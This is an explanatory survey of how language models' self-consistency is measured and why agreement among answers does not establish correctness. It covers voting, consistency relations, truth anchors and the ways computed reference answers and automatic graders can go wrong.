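# Testing language models' self-consistency against computed answers

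## What self-consistency means and how it is checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. It is self-consistent when its outputs agree with one another. These outputs may be answers to the same question asked several times, answers to related questions, or an answer and what the model writes about that answer. Researchers test for self-consistency largely because they can compare a model's outputs without an answer key, which many questions don't have.

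A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Arithmetic and computer programs are useful for detecting this because their right answers can be found by running a trusted procedure. These answers are called computed ground truth, and they don't depend on human labels or model judgments.

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other.

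### Where different answers come from

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. Near zero, sampling almost always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a greater chance of being picked. One early draw can change all the text after it, because the model continues from whatever text is already there.

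A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" may write in one sample that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the sum is 408. These intermediate steps are a reasoning trace. In another sample it may add 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, and also reach 408. In a third it may miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58 and answer 398. If five samples give the answers 408, 408, 398, 408 and 418, the majority answer is 408, because it appears most often.

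Besides chance, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, attribute variation in a model's answers to small changes in wording and to the decoding strategy. They asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, how many full stops a short string of punctuation contained. Five sampled responses with written-out reasoning gave 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The tokens selected by five different decoding strategies were 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. The majority answer was 3 by the first procedure and 4 by the second, so at least one of them was wrong.

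An agreement score therefore means little without the sampling settings used to obtain it. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can overstate inconsistency, since it makes the model produce tokens it would not normally produce. At temperature zero, the model gives nearly the same output every time, so a test that only repeats the question is almost impossible to fail.

### Four checks on one multiplication

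The simplest check is to repeat the question. A tester asks the model "What is 17 × 24?" several times in separate conversations, and a script extracts the final numbers. The score is the share that match the majority answer. In the example above, the score is three out of five.

A stricter test uses related questions. Some have the same answer as 17 × 24, such as "What is seventeen times twenty-four?" or a question about the number of eggs in 17 boxes of 24. Others change the answer in a known way. Doubling one factor doubles the product, so the answer to 34 × 24 should be twice the answer to 17 × 24. A rule that fixes how the right answers to two or more questions must be related is called a consistency relation. The tester can apply it without knowing either product, by comparing the model's two answers. Answers of 408 and 816 pass. Answers of 408 and 806 fail, and at least one of them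 must be wrong. Answers of 418 and 836 also pass, although both are wrong.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses a variant that adds an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and leaves the question itself unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. For example, a word problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace opens with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle.

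The tester can also ask the model whether its own answer is correct. Liang and colleagues show a common wording, which presents a question with a proposed answer and offers "True" and "False" as options. A model that answers 408 and then marks 408 as false has contradicted itself. If the tester can see the token probabilities, the probability of "True" gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

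Comparing the reasoning trace with the final answer requires only one output. For 17 × 24, if the trace adds 340 and 68 to get 408 but the final answer is 418, the two disagree. They also disagree if the trace miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and reaches 398 but the final answer is 408. That output fails the check even though its final answer is correct.

Nobody should expect these checks to be interchangeable. Wu and colleagues compared several of them on 16 models by measuring how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, the averages were:

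| Check | AUROC on SVAMP |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.917 |
| Same question repeated | 0.861 |
| Paraphrase | 0.841 |
| Model states its own confidence | 0.532 |

Asking a model to state its confidence is similar to having it answer and then judge its answer, but here stated confidence was almost useless. On high-school statistics questions, even the best of the four reached only 0.597. How strongly stability indicates correctness depends on the check and the subject, and Wu and colleagues could measure this only because they had the correct answers for comparison.

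### Choosing an answer and measuring a property

The word self-consistency also names a way of picking an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the greedy decoding that was then usual for reasoning problems and replaced it with a vote. They showed the model a few worked examples, sampled a number of traces (40 in the main experiments), and returned the answer that most of the traces reached. For sampled answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a with the largest count

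Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The traces serve only to reach the answers and drop out of the count. Wang and colleagues reasoned that there are many correct ways through a problem and that they all end in one place, while faulty ones are less likely to coincide.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding, 74.1% with the weighted vote and 74.4% with the unweighted one. The weights made little difference because the model gave nearly the same adjusted probability to all its outputs. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions.

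Those scores come from 2022 models, but the procedure is still in use. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple version that draws five samples at temperature 0.7, extracts each answer with a script, and takes a majority vote. Even this version needed 450 model calls for a mixed test of 90 items covering arithmetic, binary counting and a substring task.

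A vote of this kind uses agreement among traces to choose a single answer, and the output is the same whether 39 of the 40 traces supported that answer or only 9. Self-consistency as a property is the share of traces that agree, which the vote discards, or the corresponding number from one of the other checks. Voting can raise the accuracy of a model whose answers are scattered, but it does not help a model that gives the same answer every time. Voting also does not compare a trace with its own final answer, although Novikova and colleagues describe the method that way when they cite it.

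Voting also requires answers that a script can match. Wang and colleagues restricted it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A product such as 408 meets that condition, unlike an essay.

### The general form

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from a mostly MIT group, put checks of this kind into one formula. If the inputs stand in a relation R, the outputs must stand in a relation S. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and outputs y₁ to yₙ, the score is

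φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1,

where the arrow is the logician's "if … then". The score is 0 when the outputs keep the rule and −1 when they break it. Inputs that do not stand in R carry no obligation, so they score 0 whatever the model writes. Averaging φ over sampled outputs gives the model's result for that rule. Applied to the multiplication, it looks like this:

| Second question, after "What is 17 × 24?" | R: how the questions relate | S: how the answers must relate |
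|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | identical | y₂ = y₁ |
| What is seventeen times twenty-four? | same meaning | y₂ = y₁ |
| What is 34 × 24? | first factor doubled | y₂ = 2y₁ |
| What is 17 × 25? | second factor raised by one | y₂ = y₁ + 17 |

Pres and colleagues call a rule an invariance if it requires the answer to stay the same, and an equivariance if it requires the answer to change in a prescribed way. Their leading example of an invariance is that a model's answer to a factual question should not shift with the opinion the user has just expressed.

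Checking self-consistency requires a way to decide whether R and S hold. For paraphrases, the March 2026 preprint by Pres and colleagues suggests using a task-specific program or another language model to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. This is easier for multiplication, because R can be checked with algebra in the last two rows, and S can be checked in all four by comparing two integers.

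The scheme has to be extended to cover judging an answer and checking a trace, because in these tasks one output is about another. Pres and colleagues call these cases meta-level, and φ then scores whether the model's description fits its behaviour. One of their tests changes the factor that a trace presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the trace for 17 × 24 includes the step 17 × 4 = 68, changing the problem to 17 × 25 should change that step to 17 × 5 = 85 and the answer to 425.

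*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models on a score of this type, which can be computed by a rule-based system, a piece of code or another model. In its example, a model states a rule about when it refuses requests, but then behaves differently. Training can raise the score by changing the behaviour or by relaxing the rule, and consistency alone does not determine which of the two should change.

Pres and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that it often needs no outside source of truth, but they still use one in two places. Calibration compares a model's stated chance of being right with how often it is right, and they note that the model cannot supply its own accuracy figure. Training on consistency alone can also lead to trivial solutions, so they combine it with an ordinary objective based on real data or rewards. The table shows why this is necessary, since a model that answered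 0 to every multiplication would pass the first three rows, and one that always treated the second factor as one larger than it is would pass all four.

### Consistency where several answers are right

Consistency matters even when there is no single correct answer to check against. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models of the time the start of a number sequence that more than one rule could produce. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3. It continues with 15 if the rule is a bitwise OR of 3x and 3, which lines up the two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever either has a 1. Both continuations are valid, but a model contradicts itself if it continues with 19 in one conversation and names the rule that gives 15 in another.

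Bartsch and colleagues asked each model to continue a sequence and, in a separate context, to give the sequence's rule as a line of Python code. They could then test whether the rule generated both the sequence and the model's continuation. The rule and continuation matched in 67% of cases for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimated that equally capable models choosing at random among valid answers would have matched in 8.5% to 15% of cases.

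The models judged their own consistency poorly. The two weaker ones tended to call their answers consistent when they were not, while GPT-4 underestimated its own consistency. All these runs used temperature zero, which Bartsch and colleagues describe as a best case. In their analysis of token probabilities, text-davinci-003 almost always ranked the other valid continuations above every invalid one. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token, so these alternatives did not appear in the model's consistent answers.

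The models are long out of date, but the design shows that a program can check consistency even when there is no right answer to compute. Although such a check is exact and mechanical, it shows only whether the answers agree.

### Truth-anchored evaluation

Truth-anchored evaluation tests self-consistency and also compares at least some of the model's answers with independently known correct answers. An anchor is a piece of outside evidence that establishes what an answer should be. For 17 × 24, the anchor is 408, from exact integer arithmetic. If a model answers 418 to that question and 836 to 34 × 24, its answers are consistent because the second is double the first, but the anchor shows that both are wrong. An anchor can also help check answers to related questions. If a model answers 408 to 17 × 24 and follows the doubling rule, its answer to 34 × 24 must be 816, which the tester knows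 is correct without a second calculation.

The phrase has no settled definition, and a very similar one is already in use for something else. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, propose "Truth AnChoring", or TAC, as a correction for uncertainty scores. These are numbers that are supposed to flag unreliable answers, and disagreement among repeated samples is a common one. Srey and colleagues object that such scores come from the model's behaviour and may carry little information about correctness, a condition they call proxy failure. They prove a limit on what a score can do in that condition. With U for the score, C for whether the answer is correct and p for the share of correct answers,

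|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I(C, U) / (2p(1 − p)) ),

where I(C, U) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. As it approaches zero, the score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones falls to chance.

TAC uses answers already marked right or wrong to train a small neural network that converts the raw score into a probability of being correct. For example, if answers on which 80% of samples agree are right only 60% of the time, TAC should learn to convert 0.8 to about 0.6. In a test with Qwen-3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, TAC cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy for one entropy-based score from 53 percentage points to 6. The score's AUROC barely changed, rising from 0.735 to 0.739. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that remapping a score that holds no information about correctness cannot make it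 distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

TAC uses known answers to reinterpret an uncertainty score as a single probability. A truth-anchored evaluation of self-consistency instead reports agreement and correctness separately for the same answers, which shows where the model is consistently wrong.

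## Why agreement does not establish truth

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but agreement between them does not prove that any is right. This follows from logic, so it holds for any model, however capable. Whether agreement is still evidence that the answers are right depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes.

### What a contradiction proves

If a model's answers break a consistency relation, they cannot all be right. The proof needs three premises: each question has a right answer, even if nobody knows it; the relation is valid, meaning that it holds between the right answers; and the tester has read the model's answers correctly. Given these premises, the model's answers would satisfy the relation if they were all right.

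Right answers always satisfy a valid relation, but wrong answers can satisfy it too, as 418 and 836 do in the doubling test. Agreement therefore does not show that the answers are right.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this one-way inference to look for mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot grade. Its rules have the same "if … then" form that Pres and colleagues later used. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

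A consistency test depends on the relation between its questions being valid. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase their forecasting questions and then checked the paraphrases by hand, but they concede that a few may still describe a different event. If a paraphrase does, a model that answers it differently from the original question has not made a mistake.

A contradiction also doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, describes a question about the education of US senators. ChatGPT answered it correctly at temperature zero but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A tester who threw out every inconsistent answer would have thrown out the correct one too.

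### Contradictions in chess and forecasting

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It scores a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). Some changes to a position cannot affect who should win. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. If a player has only one legal move, playing it makes no difference either.

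Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's scores usually stayed the same under such changes. Across 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board shifted the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Playing a forced move shifted the score by more than 0.5 in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate, and once it was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0%.

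The number of contradictions a tester finds depends on how hard the tester looks. With Leela set to search more deeply, random sampling found shifts above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency, found them in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions over three runs. If random sampling finds no contradictions, the sample may simply have missed them.

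The forecasting tests checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of the time, followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. Paraphrases of a question must get the same answer. Forecasts of a quantity that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, must move that way too. And probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

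| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The researchers asked the identical question four times to measure random variation, which accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

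The violations prove that many of these forecasts were wrong, years before their outcomes could be known. The lower violation rates prove much less about accuracy. The special instruction cut GPT-4's violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but its violations of the other two rules rose, and nothing in the experiment suggests that its forecasts became more accurate. A program that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would never break the rules on opposites, paraphrases or Bayes' rule, even though its answers would contain no information about the future.

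### Three answers that agree and are all wrong

A model's answers to arithmetic questions can agree with each other and all be wrong. Suppose a tester asks a model for 17 × 24, then for twice that product, then for the product plus ten. If the model answers 418, 836 and 428, its answers are consistent, but all three are wrong because 17 × 24 is 408.

| Question | Model's answer | Relation to the first answer | Correct answer |
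|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | 398 | | 408 |
| Twice 17 × 24 | 796 | 2 × 398 = 796 | 816 |
| 17 × 24, plus ten | 408 | 398 + 10 = 408 | 418 |

Every answer is wrong even though all the relations between them hold. (The last answer, 408, is the right product, but the question asked for ten more.) A single slip could cause this. If a model takes 17 × 4 to be 58 and does everything else correctly, it gets 398, then 796 and 408. This is a shared error, a mistake that recurs across answers in a way that keeps them in agreement. Here the wrong answers agree because the model does the other steps correctly.

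Exact arithmetic gives 408 for the first question, so 398 is wrong. The other two answers must also be wrong, because doubling and adding ten are reversible. If 796 were the right answer to the second question, half of it would be the right answer to the first. When answers linked by reversible relations agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so checking one checks the whole set. This doesn't hold for looser relations. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 60% chance of getting through the group stage, the forecasts are compatible, but confirming one would not confirm the other.

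### The errors that relations cannot detect

*Relational Response Fields* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses linear algebra to work out, for the general case, which errors a set of relations can detect and what an anchor adds. The model's answers are written as a list z = (z₁, z₂, z₃). Each relation gives a difference that should equal a known value. In the example, z₂ − 2z₁ should be 0 and z₃ − z₁ should be 10. The relation operator D is the matrix that computes these differences, so here its rows are (−2, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).

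The model's errors in the example are h = (−10, −20, −10). Applying D to them gives zero in both rows, since −20 − 2(−10) = 0 and −10 − (−10) = 0. The errors that D maps to zero make up its null space, which here is all multiples of (1, 2, 1). Adding any of them to the answers leaves every comparison unchanged.

A method that receives only the differences Dz must therefore treat z and z + h alike, so it cannot be right in both cases. Song calls this consistency blindness and proves that the method's expected error is at least half the size of h in at least one of the two cases. This bound holds for any such method, so a better voting rule or a longer computation on the same differences cannot lower it.

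An anchor adds a row, the operator A, that picks out what outside evidence can check. Here that is the first answer, so A = (1, 0, 0) and the target is 408. Applying A to the errors gives −10, so the anchor detects them. An error now goes undetected only if both D and A turn it into zero, and for these three questions no nonzero error meets that condition.

Song also asks when relations and anchors can be used to recover the right answers as well as detect an error. Suppose the model had answered 408, 816 and 408. The first two answers fit together, but the third is ten too low to fit them. Changing the third to 418 makes all three consistent, and so does changing the first two to 398 and 796. Only the first repair is possible if the tester assumes that at most one answer is wrong. If two may be wrong, the relations don't determine which repair is correct.

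The recoverability margin expresses this as a number. For errors in at most k answers, it is

γₖ(D, A) = min √(‖Dh‖² + ‖Ah‖²) / ‖h‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers and the minimum runs over every nonzero h that changes at most 2k answers. The fraction measures how much trace a change leaves in the relations and anchors, relative to the size of the change, and γₖ is the value for the change that is hardest to notice. The limit is 2k because two rival explanations with k errors each can differ in up to 2k places.

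Song proves that γₖ is above zero exactly when every pattern of up to k errors has a unique repair. If the measurements contain noise of size up to ε, the repaired answers can be off by up to 2ε/γₖ, and in the worst case no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The mathematics is standard in signal processing, as Song says, but its application to a model's answers is new.

For the three multiplication questions, the formula gives these margins:

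| | At most one wrong answer (γ₁) | Two or more wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relations only | 0.41 | 0 |
| Relations and an anchor on 17 × 24 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The relations alone can repair a single error. But a positive γ₁, the margin for one error, does not protect against the answers 398, 796 and 408, because all three are wrong and the guarantee covers only one error. Song has a similar example in which a model answers 19 to three paraphrases of a question whose correct answer is 17. The margin is positive there too, and every method that relies on agreement would leave the answers unchanged.

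Repeating a comparison does not reveal errors it missed the first time. Song divides a relation's weight among its copies, so that sixteen copies count the same as one, and in a simulation the margin γ₂ stayed at 0.309 as the number of copies rose from one to sixteen. The margin stayed constant partly because Song chose the weights to have that effect. Without this adjustment, copies would inflate a positive margin, but a margin of zero, where the comparison shows no trace of the error, would stay at zero.

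If a model answers 408 to one paraphrase of a question and 398 to another, the disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. A third paraphrase that gets 408 indicates that 398 is wrong, provided that at most one of the three answers is wrong. Adding paraphrases can therefore help identify isolated errors, but not an error the model repeats on every paraphrase.

The placement of the anchors also matters. In another of Song's simulations, twelve answers formed six separate pairs, and an anchor on one pair gave no information about the others. The margin γ₁ stayed at zero until all six pairs had an anchor, then rose to 0.524.

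### Song's tests on arithmetic and code

Song tested the theory on small open models, using 128 arithmetic problems and 64 programming tasks. Each arithmetic problem came in four versions: the original, a paraphrase, one asking for a multiple of the answer, and one asking for the answer plus or minus a fixed number. Song converted the answers to the last two back to the original scale and took a vote. The percentages below are for arithmetic.

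| Model | Single answer | Vote over four repeats | Vote over four versions | At least one version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 37.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

The last column gives the highest score that any method could achieve by choosing among the four versions, and a checker with exact arithmetic reached it every time. Voting always scored lower, and for Phi-3-mini it did worse than taking the first answer. Phi-3-mini's highest possible score was low because on 62.5% of the problems it got none of the four versions right, so there was no correct answer to choose.

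Voting did much better on code. Each task had four equivalent descriptions, and Song compared the resulting programs by their outputs on eight test inputs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, choosing the most typical program raised the share that passed 16 further hidden tests from 31.2% to 68.8%. The other three models started between 93.8% and 98.4%, and all rose to 100%.

The main experiment tested the margin. For each suitable item, Song kept three copies of a correct response and put a real wrong response from the same model in the fourth place. A program then tried to restore the right answers under ten different arrangements of relations and anchors. In the detailed results, which cover the two smallest models, every arrangement with a positive margin (γ₁) restored all the right answers. Arrangements with a margin of zero restored between 21.5% and 89.3%, because a zero margin makes some errors impossible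 to repair, but not necessarily all.

One comparison kept the number of relations and anchors fixed and varied which answer was anchored. Three of the four answers were related to one another, and the fourth was related to none of them. Anchoring one of the three related answers restored 69.2% to 89.3%, no better than having no anchor, while anchoring the fourth restored everything.

These results fit the theory, but they could hardly have contradicted it, because the theorem guarantees recovery when exactly one of the four answers is wrong and γ₁ is positive. The setup also excludes shared errors, which matter most for self-consistency. Song tested those only on artificial data, where a shared shift left a mismatch of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, effectively zero, even though the answers were far from the truth. The description of the experiments names two models while the main results list four, and Song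 makes no claim about leading models or other subjects. The theorems also assume linear relations such as doubling and adding, and logical relations such as "if … then" generally aren't linear. The proof that relations cannot detect errors in their null space does not depend on these experiments.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement does not prove an answer right, but it should make the answer more likely to be right. There are many ways to get a multiplication wrong, so two independent mistakes should rarely produce the same number. Wang and colleagues gave much the same reason for choosing the most common of a model's sampled answers, a method that often raises accuracy.

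The objection is correct as far as it goes, and Bayes' rule shows how far that is. Let p be the chance that the model's first answer is right. Let a be the chance that a second answer agrees with a right one, and b the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. Then

P(right | agreement) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and agrees with itself on 95% of the questions it gets right. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 700 right, and 665 of those show agreement. If half of the 300 wrong answers also show agreement, an answer that shows agreement is right in 665 of 815 cases, or 82%. If 90% of the wrong answers show agreement, that falls to 665 of 935, or 71%.

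| How often wrong answers agree (b) | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 95% | 70% |

In the last row, agreement is equally common among right and wrong answers, so it is no evidence that an answer is right. How much evidence agreement provides depends on the ratio a/b, so a model can agree with itself almost all the time without giving the tester any information about which answers are right.

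The objection assumes that mistakes are independent, but they might not be. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two wrong answers to it agree. A model can also make the same mistake whenever the same numbers appear, as in the example with 17 × 4.

As an example of the first kind, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model repeatedly said no, usually explaining that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. Neither number divides it. They conclude that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a model's statement to be true. It isn't sufficient because the model gave the same wrong answer about 3691 repeatedly. Nor is it necessary, since a correct answer to the senator question came with contradictory samples.

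They then measured how well repeated sampling from GPT-3.5-turbo could separate right from wrong statements. The AUROC was 0.659 on questions about prime numbers and 0.561 on questions about senators, the latter barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. In a second test, where every statement was false, the method detected 48.2% of those about primes and 29.6% of those about senators.

Rewording the question worked far better, with an AUROC above 0.99 on both sets. For example, the model said yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" But these scores are weaker evidence for rewording than they appear, because every number in the prime set was prime and every false answer was "No". A model that said yes to every reworded question would have scored just as well without knowing anything about primes. The senator set has the same weakness with the answers reversed. On two sets of more varied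 factual questions, rewording raised the AUROC only from 0.742 to 0.813 and from 0.705 to 0.772.

Taking more samples doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. The model that is right 70% of the time repeats a right answer 95% of the time (a) and a wrong answer 50% of the time (b). If each new answer matches the first with those same chances, independently of the others, ten matching answers are about 99.9% likely to be right. But if the model has a fixed answer to 95% of the questions it gets right and half of those it gets wrong, ten matching answers are no stronger evidence than two, and the chance of being right stays at 82%. A tester who asked each question only twice could not tell these two cases apart.

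To use agreement as evidence, a tester needs to know b, which requires testing the model on questions with known answers. A value of b from one test may not apply to another, because b can change with the model and the subject, as suggested by the gap Wu and colleagues found between arithmetic and statistics.

### Agreement about the wrong object

*IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) reports the same failure in world models, which predict what will happen in a scene after an action. The models predicted how far an object slides when something strikes it at five different speeds. Each predicted distance is compatible with many combinations of weight and friction, but several distances together narrow them down. The predictions are consistent if a single combination can explain all five, and the disagreement score measures how far they are from that.

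The researchers first built four artificial models with known faults and ran them on 200 simulated objects. They scored each model's predictions alone, then again with two observed pushes of the real object included as an anchor.

| Artificial model | Disagreement, predictions alone | Disagreement, with two observed pushes | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the object's true physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
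| Always predicts a typical slide | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 |
| Changes the physics for each prediction | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Predicts that nothing moves | 4.715 | 4.114 | 6.516 |

One model always predicts a typical slide, whatever the object. Its predictions all describe the same typical object, so it looks almost as consistent as the model with the true physics. The model with changing physics has the same average error as the typical-slide model, but its predictions obviously disagree with each other. The AUROC for telling the typical-slide model from the true one was 0.70 without the anchor and 1.00 with it, although the score with the anchor fell to 0.78 when the researchers added heavy noise to the distances.

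Mehta and Baviskar then trained a real video-prediction model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on the same kind of scene. When the model was given two observed pushes of the right object, its predicted distances had a correlation of 0.91 with the true distances across objects. When the pushes were of a different object, the correlation was 0.05. The disagreement among the predictions hardly changed, at 0.159 with the right object and 0.153 with the wrong one. It was lower for the right object in 52% of cases, which is close to chance. With the anchor, that figure was 73%.

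The evidence comes from one real model, a known simulator and a single type of collision, and the anchor is available only if someone has already watched the object move. Within those limits, the anchor was very useful for choosing between predictions. Each object had three sets of predictions, one made with the right pushes, one with the wrong pushes and one with none. Picking the set with the lowest anchored disagreement gave an average error of 0.306, compared with 0.463 for picking the most self-consistent set and 0.303 for the best possible choice.

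## What makes an answer computed, and what can go wrong with it

An anchor can expose a wrong answer only if the anchor is right. Anyone can check 17 × 24, but other reference answers that people call computed are less certain because a computer did only part of the work.

### Four sources of a reference answer

A reference answer is the one a tester treats as correct. It can come from a computation, a person, a model acting as a judge, or several models that agree.

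A computation gives the same answer to everyone who repeats it, so other researchers can check the procedure for mistakes instead of trusting whoever ran it first. Human annotators can answer questions that no procedure can, but they make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score models' answers during training. The error rates it collects include about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions, and 62% for a sample of tasks that ask for a database query.

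A model acting as a judge reads a reply and decides whether it is right, often by comparing it with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared such a judge with a rule-based checker on 500 maths problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that was too strict instead. It accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

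Consensus among models has the same weakness as agreement within one model, because different models can make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### The chain behind a computed answer

To mark a model's answer right or wrong, a script relies on a question generator, a reference procedure that computes the answer, and a runtime (the software and hardware that execute the procedure). A parser then extracts the answer from the model's reply, and a comparison rule decides whether it matches the computed one. A fault in any of these parts can look like a mistake by the model.

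Suppose the question generator fills in a template to produce "What is twice 17 × 24 plus ten?" The answer is 826 if the doubling comes first and 836 if it comes last. The reference procedure computes only one of these, so a model that gives the other gets no credit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

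The reference procedure can compute the wrong thing. In Python, 408 / 5 gives 81.6, but 408 // 5 rounds down and gives 81. A tester who writes the second when the question asks for the exact quotient will mark every correct reply wrong. Decimals cause a different problem, because computers store most of them as binary approximations. Python evaluates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* avoids this by generating only expressions whose results are whole numbers. Published references also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks.

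Even a correct procedure can return different results in different runtimes. The line 408 / 5 gives 81 in Python 2 and 81.6 in Python 3. Python also doesn't fix the order of items in a set, so a program that prints a set of words may print "red, green" on one run and "green, red" on the next. Memory limits can also affect the result. In experiments with Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that some solutions ran out of memory while installing software, before the model had written any code, but the same approach worked with more generous limits.

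The parser can misread a correct reply. If a model writes "17 × 24 = 408" and the script takes the first number, it records 17. Taking the last number fixes that case but fails on "408, which is 10 less than 418". A script that stops at a comma reads "1,224" as 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of maths problems, by up to ten points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that errors can also enter the reference answer, because parsing it directly can alter the mathematical expression.

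The comparison rule can be too strict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 for a probability because the reference was 448/15625, which is the same number. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that were rejected over even smaller differences, such as "f(x)=2x" where the reference has a space between the 2 and the x.

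Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research. The grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% before Anthropic found this and other faults, and 95% afterwards. The researchers also changed the scaffold, the software through which the model uses its tools, and Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes much of the improvement to that change.

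A rule can also be too loose. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. It would accept 40,801 for 170 × 240, which is 40,800. They also cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, even though every answer was mathematically identical to the reference.

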